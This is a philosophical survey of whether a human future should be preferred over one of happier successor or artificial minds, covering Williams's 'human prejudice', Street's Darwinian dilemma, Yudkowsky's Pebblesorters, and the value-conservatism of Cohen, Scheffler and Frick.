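Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators join the aliens because they think the aliens are right, not because resistance is hopeless. The resisters organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares them to Basques who defend their identity against a larger group that wants to absorb them. Loyalty to one's people is an ethical concept, though "Basque" is not, and even those who reject the concept understand it. Loyalty to one's species is an ethical concept of the same kind. Williams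 says we already use it whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. We have never had to spell it out because no other creature we know of could be loyal to a different species in the same way.

He also uses the case to challenge the collaborators. He grants that they could rely on arguments that humans and aliens both accept, and that these arguments might justify removing our prejudices. He then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, decide that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A collaborator who objects at this point can't be sure that his reluctance isn't just another prejudice in favour of his own kind. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

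Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but said that if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should accept it. Savulescu replied less directly that people might have most reason to resist out of self-interest, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert even when he has a duty to die for his country. Grau complains that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified without appealing to loyalty to humans. Savulescu is also inclined to believe that moral status comes in degrees, and he accepts that, if it does, smarter people have more of a right to live. He says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

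But people who reject loyalty to the species don't have to become collaborators. They may believe that all persons have a right to run their own lives, so the aliens would be wronging us whatever species we belonged to. To see whether this belief is what moves us, we can imagine the same aliens going to a planet of intelligent squid, who beg to be left alone. If we side with the squid too, we are objecting to how the aliens treat persons, and our reaction is not evidence of loyalty to humans.

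In a better test, the aliens would ask for the planet instead of using force, and everyone on Earth would freely decide to have no more children so that the aliens could have it. Someone who thinks this would be a terrible loss, even though the aliens would live at least as well as we do, probably cares about humanity as such.

### Is species membership arbitrary?

Savulescu says at least six times that species membership is arbitrary. He thinks that being human just means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with other humans, and that neither matters morally. He imagines that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind very much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us.

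Grau draws a different conclusion. Most people had an idea of a human being long before anyone knew about chromosomes, and he thinks this everyday idea is the one that matters morally. We would still regard our silicon neighbours as human in that sense. Grau notes that Tatiana Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also denies that Williams relied on a purely biological concept.

This is a good answer to the charge that being human is only about chromosomes, but it doesn't show that the everyday idea of being human deserves our loyalty, since ideas about race were also part of everyday life long before anyone studied genes. The answer also makes the preference for humans less definite. If silicon people can be human because they live among us as neighbours and friends, some of humanity's successors might be human too.

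McMahan compared species with race in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), before Williams's essay appeared. He allowed that if the bare biological link between parent and child matters morally, the link between members of a species might matter slightly. But he thought it could hardly matter more than belonging to the same race, which is a similar kind of link. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), he criticised the view that humans have higher status because of their species, and that this status gives reasons that could apply to every moral agent. Williams made no such claim, because the loyalty he defends is agent-relative.

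McMahan is a moral individualist, which means he thinks that how we should treat someone depends on that individual's own characteristics. In a passage that Grau quotes, he admits that moral individualists will find it hard to justify treating dead humans differently from dead animals. He asks whether these customs count against the theory or the other way around.

Cora Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that Singer and McMahan misunderstood Williams's essay, which she connects with his criticisms of moral theory. This helps explain why the two sides keep failing to address each other's arguments. The critics want a general principle that permits loyalty to a species but forbids loyalty to a race. Williams didn't think we needed such a principle to tell a good loyalty from a bad one. We can judge each by what we know about it and by the other things we care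 about. We know racism has depended on lies and has done terrible harm to people who could say what was being done to them.

If we judge loyalties in this way, loyalty to humans can't be exempt, and Williams accepts this. He says that lies, coercive rhetoric and violence often go with group loyalty, and that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular ways we treat animals. He also thinks that concern for animals is already part of a human outlook, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "humane" partly as showing compassion to "the lower animals". Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing", and allows that an animal's moral status might sometimes equal or exceed a human's. He claims only that being human can count morally, and doesn't try to say how much.

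Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2018) defends a stronger view, that we have reasons to care about human beings that don't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. He thinks being human is itself ethically relevant, so people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as anyone else. This protects the people who fell below Steinbock's minimum, and unlike Kagan's view, it doesn't depend on whether they could have been persons. But a view about what we owe to human beings doesn't settle whether there should always be human beings. If everyone freely stopped having children, the children they never had wouldn't exist to have rights.

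### The Basque and the racist

Williams makes a good case that loyalty to the species is a coherent ethical idea. People can favour humans without being confused or secretly believing that the universe agrees with them. But many bad loyalties are coherent too, so Tomas still has to explain how he differs from the man who hopes that everyone on Earth will one day be white.

A Basque is not a racist for hoping that there will still be Basques in a thousand years, though he would be if he hoped that there would be nobody else. Tomas likes the shared future best, with its many other minds, so his hope is more like wanting the Basques to survive than like wanting everyone to be white. But his rule, which puts human survival before everything else, goes too far, since a decent Basque would not make a billion other people miserable so that the Basques could survive.

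Even if Tomas had a better rule, he would have shown only that his loyalty is permissible. Ruth doesn't share it, and nothing in *The Human Prejudice* shows that she has made a mistake. Williams could tell her that her concern for total welfare has no deeper foundation than Tomas's loyalty, but not that its foundation is weaker.

If Williams is right, living humans may resist being replaced by the minds of the successor future, even if those minds would be happier and kinder. But he could not say that the successor future is worse from every point of view, because he didn't believe that any point of view stood above all the others. The successors might be loyal to their own kind, and he would have to recognise their loyalty as the same ethical idea. Anyone who claims that the universe would be poorer without humans, whoever was left in it, needs a different argument.

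The kept-humans future is closer to the case of the managerial aliens, who let humans live but take away some of what is distinctive about them. Williams says people may respect group loyalty for the sense it can give of a life with "a rich and particular character". If machines bred humans for their genes or put them on display, their lives would have very little of that character. Someone loyal to humanity in this sense would have good reason to fight to prevent such a future. They need not agree with Tomas that it is the second best of the five, and might even prefer that humanity died out.

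## Whether a terminal value can be justified at all, 2006 to 2011

Suppose Ruth keeps asking Tomas why there should still be humans in a thousand years, until he can only say that humanity is worth having for its own sake. His preference looks groundless without a further reason, but any further reason would make humanity a means to something else, and the preference would no longer be terminal.

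Ruth has the same problem. She wants as much welfare as possible, and if she could say what welfare was for, it would not be her terminal value either. A chain of reasons has to stop, go round in a circle or continue forever, and nobody can give an endless series of reasons. So we can't justify a terminal value by pointing out what it leads to, as we can with giving penicillin. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be justified in another way.

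### Facts, outlooks and bare preferences

Moral realists think that a terminal value can be correct, much as a belief can. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) defines realism as the claim that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements. A realist thinks that Hitler was depraved, and would have been even if everybody had come to admire him after long reflection. On this view, a chain of reasons can stop at a fact, such as that pain is bad, without anything else having to make it true.

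It is hard to say what sort of fact this would be. J. L. Mackie objected in 1977 that objective values would have to be unlike anything else we know of. Derek Parfit, one of the best-known recent realists, replied that values, like numbers, are not in the universe at all. Richard Yetter Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) that Parfit thought we could know some moral truths as we know that 2 + 2 = 4, by fully understanding them. Chappell sympathises but is not sure that the position is coherent. The position also gives Ruth and Tomas little help, since each might find a different value self-evident.

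Constructivists think that a value is correct if it survives scrutiny from within a person's own outlook. In a 2008 definition that Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Street holds that something is a reason for you if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint" of your other judgements about reasons. The scrutiny ends in reflective equilibrium, the state we reach by adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. We check each value against the rest, as we check a crossword answer against the words that cross it, so no single value has to support all the others. Someone who rewrites Tomas's rule because of where it puts the slightly miserable captives is adjusting a principle to fit a judgement about a case.

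Constructivists disagree about whose point of view determines our reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists derive moral obligations from what it is to be a rational agent, so the obligations bind every rational being. Street holds that your reasons depend on what you in particular value. If, as Schwartz and Velasco (2019) argue, neither approach can explain even an ordinary truth such as "Ann has reason to buy a calculator", constructivists need a better definition. They say this truth follows neither from Ann's own point of view nor from that of agents in general.

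On a third view, our most basic preferences are neither correct nor incorrect. David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason does not forbid a man to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger. Such a man may be horrible, but his preference is not mistaken. We can use reason only to tell him that he has false beliefs or has chosen a poor way to protect his finger. Chappell objects that if no end is worth pursuing, the means to it aren't worth pursuing either, and compares the view to an irrigation system with no water in it. A follower of Hume could answer that our desires make ends worth pursuing.

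### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Bernard Williams, whose essay defended loyalty to humanity, had argued much earlier, in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what he already cares about. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink what is in his glass if, unknown to him, it is petrol. But deliberation has to start from an existing motive, which Williams illustrated with the story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all the men in the family were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams said that if no amount of clear thinking would lead Owen from his own concerns to the army, he has no reason to enlist.

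Ruth could be like Owen Wingrave. If she knows all the facts, thinks clearly and still does not care whether the human species continues, then on Williams's view Tomas can call her cold, but he can't truthfully tell her that she has a reason to care.

Parfit had a counterexample to views of this kind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that on Tuesday he will be in agony and regret his choice, but this doesn't bother him. Parfit judged that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational". In a 1995 interview, he compared the man with people who put off an ordeal knowing that the delay will make it worse. The ordeal won't be "any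 less painful, or any less ours", he said, because it is further away.

A follower of Williams or Hume could agree that the man is irrational because he treats like cases differently. He minds pain on six days of the week, though it feels no different on the seventh. But he could remove this inconsistency by ceasing to care about future pain on any day, and Parfit thought this would make him worse. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they want now.

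David Sobel replied in the same year that people who base reasons on desires can accept this conclusion about what the man should do. They need only add that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help your later self get it. The man will want his agony to stop on Tuesday, so on Monday he already has a reason to prevent it. Chappell points out that this gives up Williams's idea that reasons come from what a person cares about now. It also makes the desire to escape agony no better than any other desire. If the man were going to spend Tuesday wanting to count blades of grass, that desire would give him the same sort of reason. *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* (Shemmer 2020) describes how theorists who base reasons on desires disagree about whether future desires give us reasons now.

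Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. She thought he seems crazy because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. If his preferences change at midnight, he is almost like two people at war. The rest of the week he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. If he instead stays indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while feeling it, he might be like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals, and it is no longer obvious that he has made a mistake.

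Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that this calm man is the wrong test case. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. So Tuesday pain really is different for him, and he has a good reason to prefer it. A proper test would offer him a choice between moderate suffering next Wednesday and intense suffering next Tuesday, when a machine would make him believe that it was Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

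This is a good reply to Street's example. It doesn't quite refute her, because she could say that a man who coherently picked Tuesday would be very strange but not mistaken. Most of us find that hard to believe, and people who base all reasons on desires have to either believe it or explain why it only seems false.

### Is "human" like "Tuesday"?

One form of the preference for humans resembles the Tuesday man's. Someone with this preference cares about a human's toothache but not about an equally bad one in another creature, though the difference in species doesn't change how the toothache feels. Parfit made a related argument against the theory that each person should always put his own interests first. Its defenders say it is irrational to ignore your own future pain, because pain feels just as bad later as it does now. But pain also feels just as bad in someone else. If feeling just as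 bad is a reason to ignore when a pain occurs, it also seems to be a reason to ignore whose pain it is, and nothing in the argument restricts it to people.

The Tuesday man disregards pain that he finds bad on other days, whereas Tomas can want humans to exist without disregarding anyone's pain. Parfit thought it reasonable to care about other things more than one's own happiness. He imagined choosing a painful death to save several strangers, even though he could have had a long and pleasant life without remorse.

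Being human also offers more to value than being a Tuesday does. Tomas can describe what he loves about human beings even if he wouldn't accept a substitute with the same qualities, just as a widow can describe what she loved about her husband without wanting to marry someone just like him. This shows that his preference is not senseless, but not that it is a good one, since people have also found plenty to love in their bloodlines.

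### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If realists are right, there is a fact about whether Tomas's preference is a good one. Street's 2006 paper is about how we could ever find out. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
2. According to realists, some truths about value don't depend on what anyone values.
3. Either natural selection pushed us towards those truths because they were true, or its influence had nothing to do with them.
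4. If its influence had nothing to do with them, most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
5. If it pushed us towards them because they were true, then grasping them must have helped our ancestors to reproduce, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
6. So realists must accept either an implausible scepticism or bad science.

Street supports the first premise by listing judgements that people make almost everywhere, such as that we should return favours and help our children before strangers. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. If we had evolved like lions, males might see nothing wrong with killing another male's offspring. She grants that nobody inherits fully formed moral opinions, and that people often reject their first reactions after thinking about them. She claims only that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered values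 would have been too.

Street argues that if natural selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, our values could be correct only by a fluke, as if we had set out for Bermuda, let the wind and tides steer, and happened to arrive. Reason could not fix this, according to Street, because we can only judge some values by relying on others, and natural selection shaped them all.

Realists may prefer to say that evolution selected creatures who could recognise what they had reason to do. Parfit suggested that this ability might be to us what speed is to cheetahs. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. A Venus flytrap that shuts on insects gets fed, and a parent who feels that she must feed her baby has more surviving children, whether or not it is true that she must. By contrast, we can't explain why noticing fires and predators helped our ancestors survive without supposing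 that there were fires and predators. Street adds that people everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, a tendency much better explained by its effect on reproduction than by outsiders mattering less. Her examples of judgements with a Darwinian explanation include the belief that killing a human is far more serious than killing another animal. Later writers used arguments of this kind against speciesism in particular.

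Realists have replied to both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers a single normative claim, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is true, then natural selection, by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain, led us towards true judgements without having to detect which ones were true. If it is false, we are probably badly wrong about value, and realists should admit it. He concludes that Street's argument gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. Street could answer that we can't tell which case we are in without using the judgements she has put in doubt.

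The 2011 course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* describes another common response, that Street's argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If Street is right about reasons for action, then what we ought to believe also seems to depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers think is absurd. Street had already said in 2006 that she thought the argument could extend that far, but her opponents will regard that extension as a reason to reject it.

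Pain is the realist's best example, because it is hard to believe that agony is bad only because of our attitudes. Street replies that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, say they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it would be odd to insist that he still had a reason to stop it. And if we say it isn't pain unless he dislikes it, then the badness of pain does depend on an attitude. Realists can reasonably answer that they never denied this. They can agree that a sensation has to hurt to be bad, and claim only that its badness doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

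Street's dilemma threatens Ruth as well as Tomas, since natural selection also explains why we hate pain. But if the realist's answer about pain succeeds, it helps Ruth more. A dog can hate a sensation as much as a human can, and perhaps a digital mind can too. Tomas can't point to any experience that makes the value of humanity as hard to deny as the badness of agony. The objective goods Chappell suggests, including happiness, achievement, friendship and helping others in need, don't require humans either.

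### The Pebblesorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay separated what we want for its own sake from our beliefs about how to get it. It left open whether wanting one thing instead of another can be justified. He answered that question in a series of essays in the summer of 2008, using a species he had invented in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. The Pebblesorters care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They will break up a heap of 38 to make two heaps of 19, and they see no point in music.

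A human calls pebble-sorting arbitrary, which for Yudkowsky means that it seems to need a justification and has none. The Pebblesorters would say the same about music, but Yudkowsky thinks they would be using a different word, which he writes with a "p". In his terms, it is p-right to break up a heap of 38, and it is right to care about sentient beings. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree on both statements, so they don't disagree about what is right, but they do different things, and only humans are trying to do what is right.

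It doesn't follow that whatever humans favour is right. Yudkowsky says he takes the human side against the Pebblesorters because it is right, not because it is human. He called one of the essays "No License To Be Human". We have to judge with human brains and standards, but those standards contain things like mercy and fairness, not a rule that humans are always correct. If a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would become a human value, but it would not become right in the sense we use the word now.

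A standard doesn't have to persuade everyone, either. Yudkowsky imagines five people who find a pie in the woods. One of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. Even if the others never convince him, they can still divide the pie into fifths, and this is fair because Dennis's agreement isn't part of what "fair" means.

Yudkowsky denied that he was a relativist. Some readers were not convinced, and one complained that the whole argument works just as well for the Pebblesorters if we add a "p" throughout. Street had already discussed views like this, on which our actual attitudes fix what "good" refers to, and it would still refer to the same things if our attitudes changed. She counts them as antirealist because another community could fix its own word in the same way, and neither side could show that the other had made a mistake. Yudkowsky accepts that much. He seems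 right that we needn't give up mercy because a Pebblesorter can't see the point of it, but his view offers nothing to someone who hoped that something beyond human values would justify them.

His argument is about values that humans hold, which need not be about humans, so it also does not defend a human future. Ruth's concern for the welfare of all minds is a human value, and so is a monk's concern for insects, whereas a machine could have a goal that was entirely about humans, such as keeping exactly a million of them alive. The claim that we can only judge by human standards therefore does not support Tomas, because a civilisation of kind and funny successors might be very good by those standards. Yudkowsky suspected that laughter would be much rarer in the universe than mercy, and whether successors would keep enough of what we care about became a separate dispute. But Tomas would want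 humans to exist even if successors did satisfy our values.

### Mistaken, inconsistent or uninformed

The views differ over whether Tomas's preference could be wrong, and over whether he and Ruth could both be right.

| View | When a preference for humans is mistaken | Could Ruth and Tomas both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | When it conflicts with truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes | Not if both are making agent-neutral claims |
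| Kantian constructivism | When it breaks a requirement that binds all rational beings | Only where reason leaves the choice open |
| Street's constructivism | When it would not survive the person's own reflection | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's view | When it fails the standard that people mean by "right" | Only if they mean different things by "right" |
| Hume's view | Never | Neither can be right or wrong |

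Yudkowsky's view is hardest to apply here because Ruth and Tomas are both human. If humans share one standard underneath their disagreements, at least one of the two has misunderstood it, and more thought might show which. If humans don't share a standard, Ruth and Tomas are each a sort of Pebblesorter to the other.

Even on Hume's view, people can discover that their preference rests on a factual error. A woman may want the future to be human only because she thinks machines can't feel anything, and then learn that some do. She can also be inconsistent, for example by treating a computer copy of her own grandmother as family but copies of other people's grandmothers as software. Neither criticism has much force against Tomas or Ruth once they have their facts right and their rules are consistent.

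These views also differ on what we could hope for from successors who didn't care about us. If Street or Hume is right, such beings might be perfectly informed and consistent, and we would have no argument that was certain to persuade them. A realist can hope that sufficiently clever successors would discover that humans were worth keeping, but must allow that they might discover the opposite.

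## Valuing humanity because it already exists, 2011 to 2018

Few parents would swap their daughter for a cleverer or happier girl, and they can refuse without believing that she is the best child. Someone might care about humanity in the same way, wanting it to continue without ranking humans above other minds. G. A. Cohen, Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick each developed a view roughly like this.

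### Sooner or later

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the stars will burn out. James Lenman (2002) argued in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter when this happens. He rejected the idea that human history is a grand story with a higher purpose. But he thought people in a given generation can reasonably care about what comes after them. They want successors who will think about them and their work, much as many people want children to leave behind something they value. Lenman thought this wish could be central to a good life. It can also go too far, as when a couple have a baby they know will suffer terribly.

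These reasons are agent-relative. People in 2100 may want there to be people in 2150, but a neutral observer would have no reason to prefer extinction in 2150 to extinction in 2100. Some generation has to be the last, and delaying extinction only changes which one it is. And if we want successors so that someone will remember us and read our books, they may not have to be human.

### The better statue

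*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, thought that a thing's value gives us a reason to keep it. He had written a draft on the subject by 2004 and died in 2009, before the final essay was published.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had carved it from a unique material, then realised he could destroy it and use the material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. If *David* has 100 units of beauty and *Eve* would have 105, someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should destroy *David* to gain 5 units. Cohen thinks this person treats the statue as a mere container for beauty. If a statue is valuable in itself, we should care about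 the statue, not just about how much value there is.

Cohen called this "particular value". Unlike particular value, personal value is agent-relative, because it depends on a thing's relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress because it is hers, even if she could have a finer one. Cohen thought human beings have both kinds of value, because they have a certain form of value and also "they are us". He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, because some of them, perhaps including envy, are part of the package we cherish.

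Savulescu had complained that species membership is arbitrary, but he and his co-authors recognise that this is no problem for Cohen's view. On that view, humanity is worth preserving because it is valuable and already exists. If evolution had given us a very different nature, that would have been the one to preserve. Even an alien who thinks his own species is much better has a reason to leave us alone.

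A critic might call this status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever one already has. Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argued that such a bias is sometimes fully rational, and that a preference for existing things of value explains some compelling parts of common-sense morality. That seems right about parents and their daughters. Humanity differs from a daughter or a statue, though, because all its present members will die within about 120 years, and preserving it means creating people who don't exist yet. Pugh and colleagues point out that Cohen's argument applies to future humans only if humanity itself is an existing thing. Perhaps it is, in the same way that All Souls College in Oxford, which Cohen used as an example of something worth preserving, still exists even though all its fellows have been replaced many times since 1438.

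Cohen's argument also has a gap, because a person can value particular things without any bias towards those that already exist. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Travis Quigley (2024) uses Scheffler's example of a painter called Jill against Cohen. Jill cares about paintings as individual things, not as containers for beauty, but she would rather make new ones than look after old ones. She might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be slightly worse. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, adds that we have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

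History may fill the gap. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo makes *Eve* from spare material, leaving *David* intact, then immediately sees how to make something better by breaking *Eve* up. Hardly anyone would mind much if he did, because nobody has had time to grow fond of *Eve*, whereas people have admired *David* for five centuries. Humanity's history is much longer than *David*'s, so appealing to history helps Tomas. But Reuben Sass observes in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge acts by their outcomes can also count historical significance as valuable. Ruth could include it in humanity's total and go on adding up value as before.

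### The asteroid and the empty nurseries

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks you to suppose you know throughout your life that you will live to a good age, but that thirty days after your death an asteroid will destroy all human life. He expects that you would feel grief and despair, and that many of your projects would come to seem pointless, such as spending decades looking for a cancer cure when there will soon be no patients.

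Scheffler gives another example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, to address the possibility that we would be upset only because our family and friends would die early. Everyone has become infertile, and no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody will die early, but there will be no one after the people now alive. He thinks this too would cause despair, so we must care about people we will never meet. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he says that in a specific sense our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. Most people find plenty worth doing even though they know they will die. He thinks this would be much harder if we knew that humanity was about to disappear.

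Scheffler is predicting how people would react, and some would surely react differently. A cancer researcher might give up her work, but a man who enjoys fishing with his brother would probably keep fishing. The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that Scheffler makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next for its meaning and the last generation loses everything. Antti Kauppinen replied that the troubles of some distant last generation needn't affect the meaning of our lives. This is a fair answer, but if we need only a few centuries of successors to give our work a point, Scheffler's examples give us no reason to care whether anyone is alive in a million years.

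In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gave four kinds of reasons for caring about later people. We have an interest in their existence because our lives would be poorer without it. We value things such as music and science, which will last only if someone looks after them. Many of us love humanity. There is also a kind of reciprocity, since later people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for much of the point of what we do.

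In the same book, Scheffler offered a different basis for conservatism from Cohen's. As Nebel explains it, Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves being attached to it, and that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, which must already exist. We can't yet love a replacement, even if we know that we would. This explains why Jill needn't preserve paintings she isn't attached to. Scheffler also doesn't think we must care about every valuable thing, so Ruth may have no such reason to preserve humanity if she isn't attached to it.

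### Could machines be our heirs?

Love of humanity seems to require humans, but perhaps intelligent machines could satisfy Scheffler's other reasons by looking after our music, continuing our research and giving our work a point. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that they might even do this better than humans. His model is Lal, the daughter built by the android Data in *Star Trek*. Danaher's artificial offspring would see the world much as we do and care about similar things, but they would be much less vulnerable to disease and could live long enough to travel between stars. They would need no oxygen or food, so they might carry on our projects after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Danaher thinks we have a reason to create them if our lives get some of their meaning from those who come after us and artificial offspring are more likely to keep going. He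 does not say that this reason outweighs every other, or that people should stop having children.

Danaher tests the idea with a variant of the asteroid example, in which the next generation consists entirely of beings like Data and a catastrophe, perhaps a computer virus, will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He thinks this would distress us about as much as the original case, and concludes that we could care just as much about artificial successors.

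Many people would probably be distressed, but this shows only that they would rather have artificial successors than none. A better test is a version of the infertility case in which no more babies will be born, but millions of beings like Lal will take over the hospitals, laboratories and orchestras. If your despair vanished on hearing this, as Ruth's might, you mainly wanted someone to carry on. If you still felt that something terrible was happening, as Tomas would, you probably wanted there to be humans.

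Danaher is less convincing about consciousness. He says that we infer other people's consciousness from their behavior and could do the same for artificial offspring, so we needn't worry more that machines will lack feelings than that future humans will. But we also know that future humans will have brains like ours, which grew in the same way, and we know from our own case that such brains can produce experiences. Machines might behave as we do without experiencing anything.

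His argument also covers only successors who are fairly similar to us. He says very different minds might not care about our projects. Successors could be less similar than this and still address some other reasons for regretting human extinction. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that an early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. Creatures quite unlike us might finish some of that business, such as a mathematical proof, though they could hardly finish a human family's quarrel.

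### Frick and the value of the species

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that sustaining humanity is the right response to its final value, the value it has for its own sake. Mogensen reports that Frick bases this value on humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. The second reason explains why many people want humanity to last a very long time without wanting as many people as the Earth can hold. Similarly, someone can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible.

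Frick's view also suits people who think that creating a happy person is not good in itself. They can still say that extinction is bad because it would destroy something valuable, even though they can't appeal to all the happy people who would never exist.

A puzzle about creating people complicates this. Suppose that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Compare three worlds that are the same except for one possible person, Anna. She never exists in None, has a life at welfare level 5 in Five, and has one at level 6 in Six. Six is better than Five because Anna is better off. So Five and Six can't both be exactly as good as None, and "neither better nor worse" must mean something looser than "equally good". Yet raising Anna's welfare by a whole unit, from Five to Six, still doesn't make the world better than None.

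The value of humanity's survival could disappear in the same way. Survival brings billions of new people, and a world with both might be no better than a world with neither. The economist and philosopher John Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out the value of good things. Mogensen thinks it is a serious obstacle to concluding that humanity's survival would be better overall. Frick could reply that we may have a reason to preserve a valuable thing whether or not doing so makes the world better. But then Tomas could no longer say that a human future is the better one, only that we have a reason to bring it about.

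If Frick is right about why humanity is valuable, intelligent and affectionate successors may be just as valuable. He can accept this and still care about humanity, just as people still care about their city's cathedral when a neighbouring city builds another. But such successors might themselves be part of humanity. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that what we take humanity to be is tied to what we value about it, and someone who values only intelligence and affection has little reason to insist on human bodies.

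### Bad things, big gains and slow changes

Existing does not make something worth preserving, as slavery shows. Cohen agrees, because his bias favours only things that are valuable on the whole, and he holds that justice always overrides it. His bias therefore favours preserving humanity only if humanity is valuable on the whole. Nozick wrote in 1989, with the Holocaust in mind, that it now "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species that did this had lost its worthy status. Mogensen adds that humans threaten the things a conservative wants to keep. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as animals did in the five great mass extinctions.

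These are good reasons for humans to behave better, but weaker reasons to be content with human extinction. The end of humanity would also be the end of the Jewish people, whom the Nazis were trying to destroy. A conservative who wants to save species can ask humans to stop destroying forests without wanting humans to go extinct. But if the future held so much suffering that humanity did far more harm than good, Cohen's bias would not justify preserving it.

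It is harder to say how strong the bias should be. Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) quotes an early version of the essay, in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with others. He plainly didn't think it always outweighs them. Pugh and colleagues give the example of Jessie, an arthritic old dog whose family could have her put down and get a livelier puppy. The family shouldn't do it just to have a better pet. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put her down, but the family should still be sad about it.

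This matters for the choice between humans and successors. A modest bias would be enough to justify keeping *David* rather than replacing it with an *Eve* that was 5 percent more beautiful. But ten billion humans living at level 8 have a total welfare of 80 billion, while the minds in Ruth's successor future have 10,000 billion, which is 125 times as much. Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 for replacing humans with artificial minds, also had a significantly better world in mind. If welfare is the right measure, Cohen might have to accept the loss of humanity and say only that we should mourn it. He could answer that justice forbids sacrificing people who are already alive, but that wouldn't apply if everyone freely agreed to have no children.

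Quigley offers a way to judge when the bias is excessive. He thinks we have reason to keep what we are attached to because losing it is painful, and that some attachment is justified because people who are always looking for something better are rarely content. A man should not be ready to leave his wife whenever he meets someone slightly more suitable, but he shouldn't put up with everything either. This reasoning is sensible for marriage but gives weaker support for preserving humanity, because if the last humans were happy to let the species end, nobody would be left to feel the loss.

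Cohen's view can allow for change. He wanted All Souls to keep its character, though its details could change. The college has kept that character since acquiring plumbing and electricity, but a modern glass tower in the middle of the main quad would damage it. Pugh and colleagues compare the plumbing with the rise in average IQ scores over recent generations, which hardly anyone regrets. They think some biological enhancements could be just as respectful of what we already have, and that slowing the loss of memory or hearing in old age would even conserve it.

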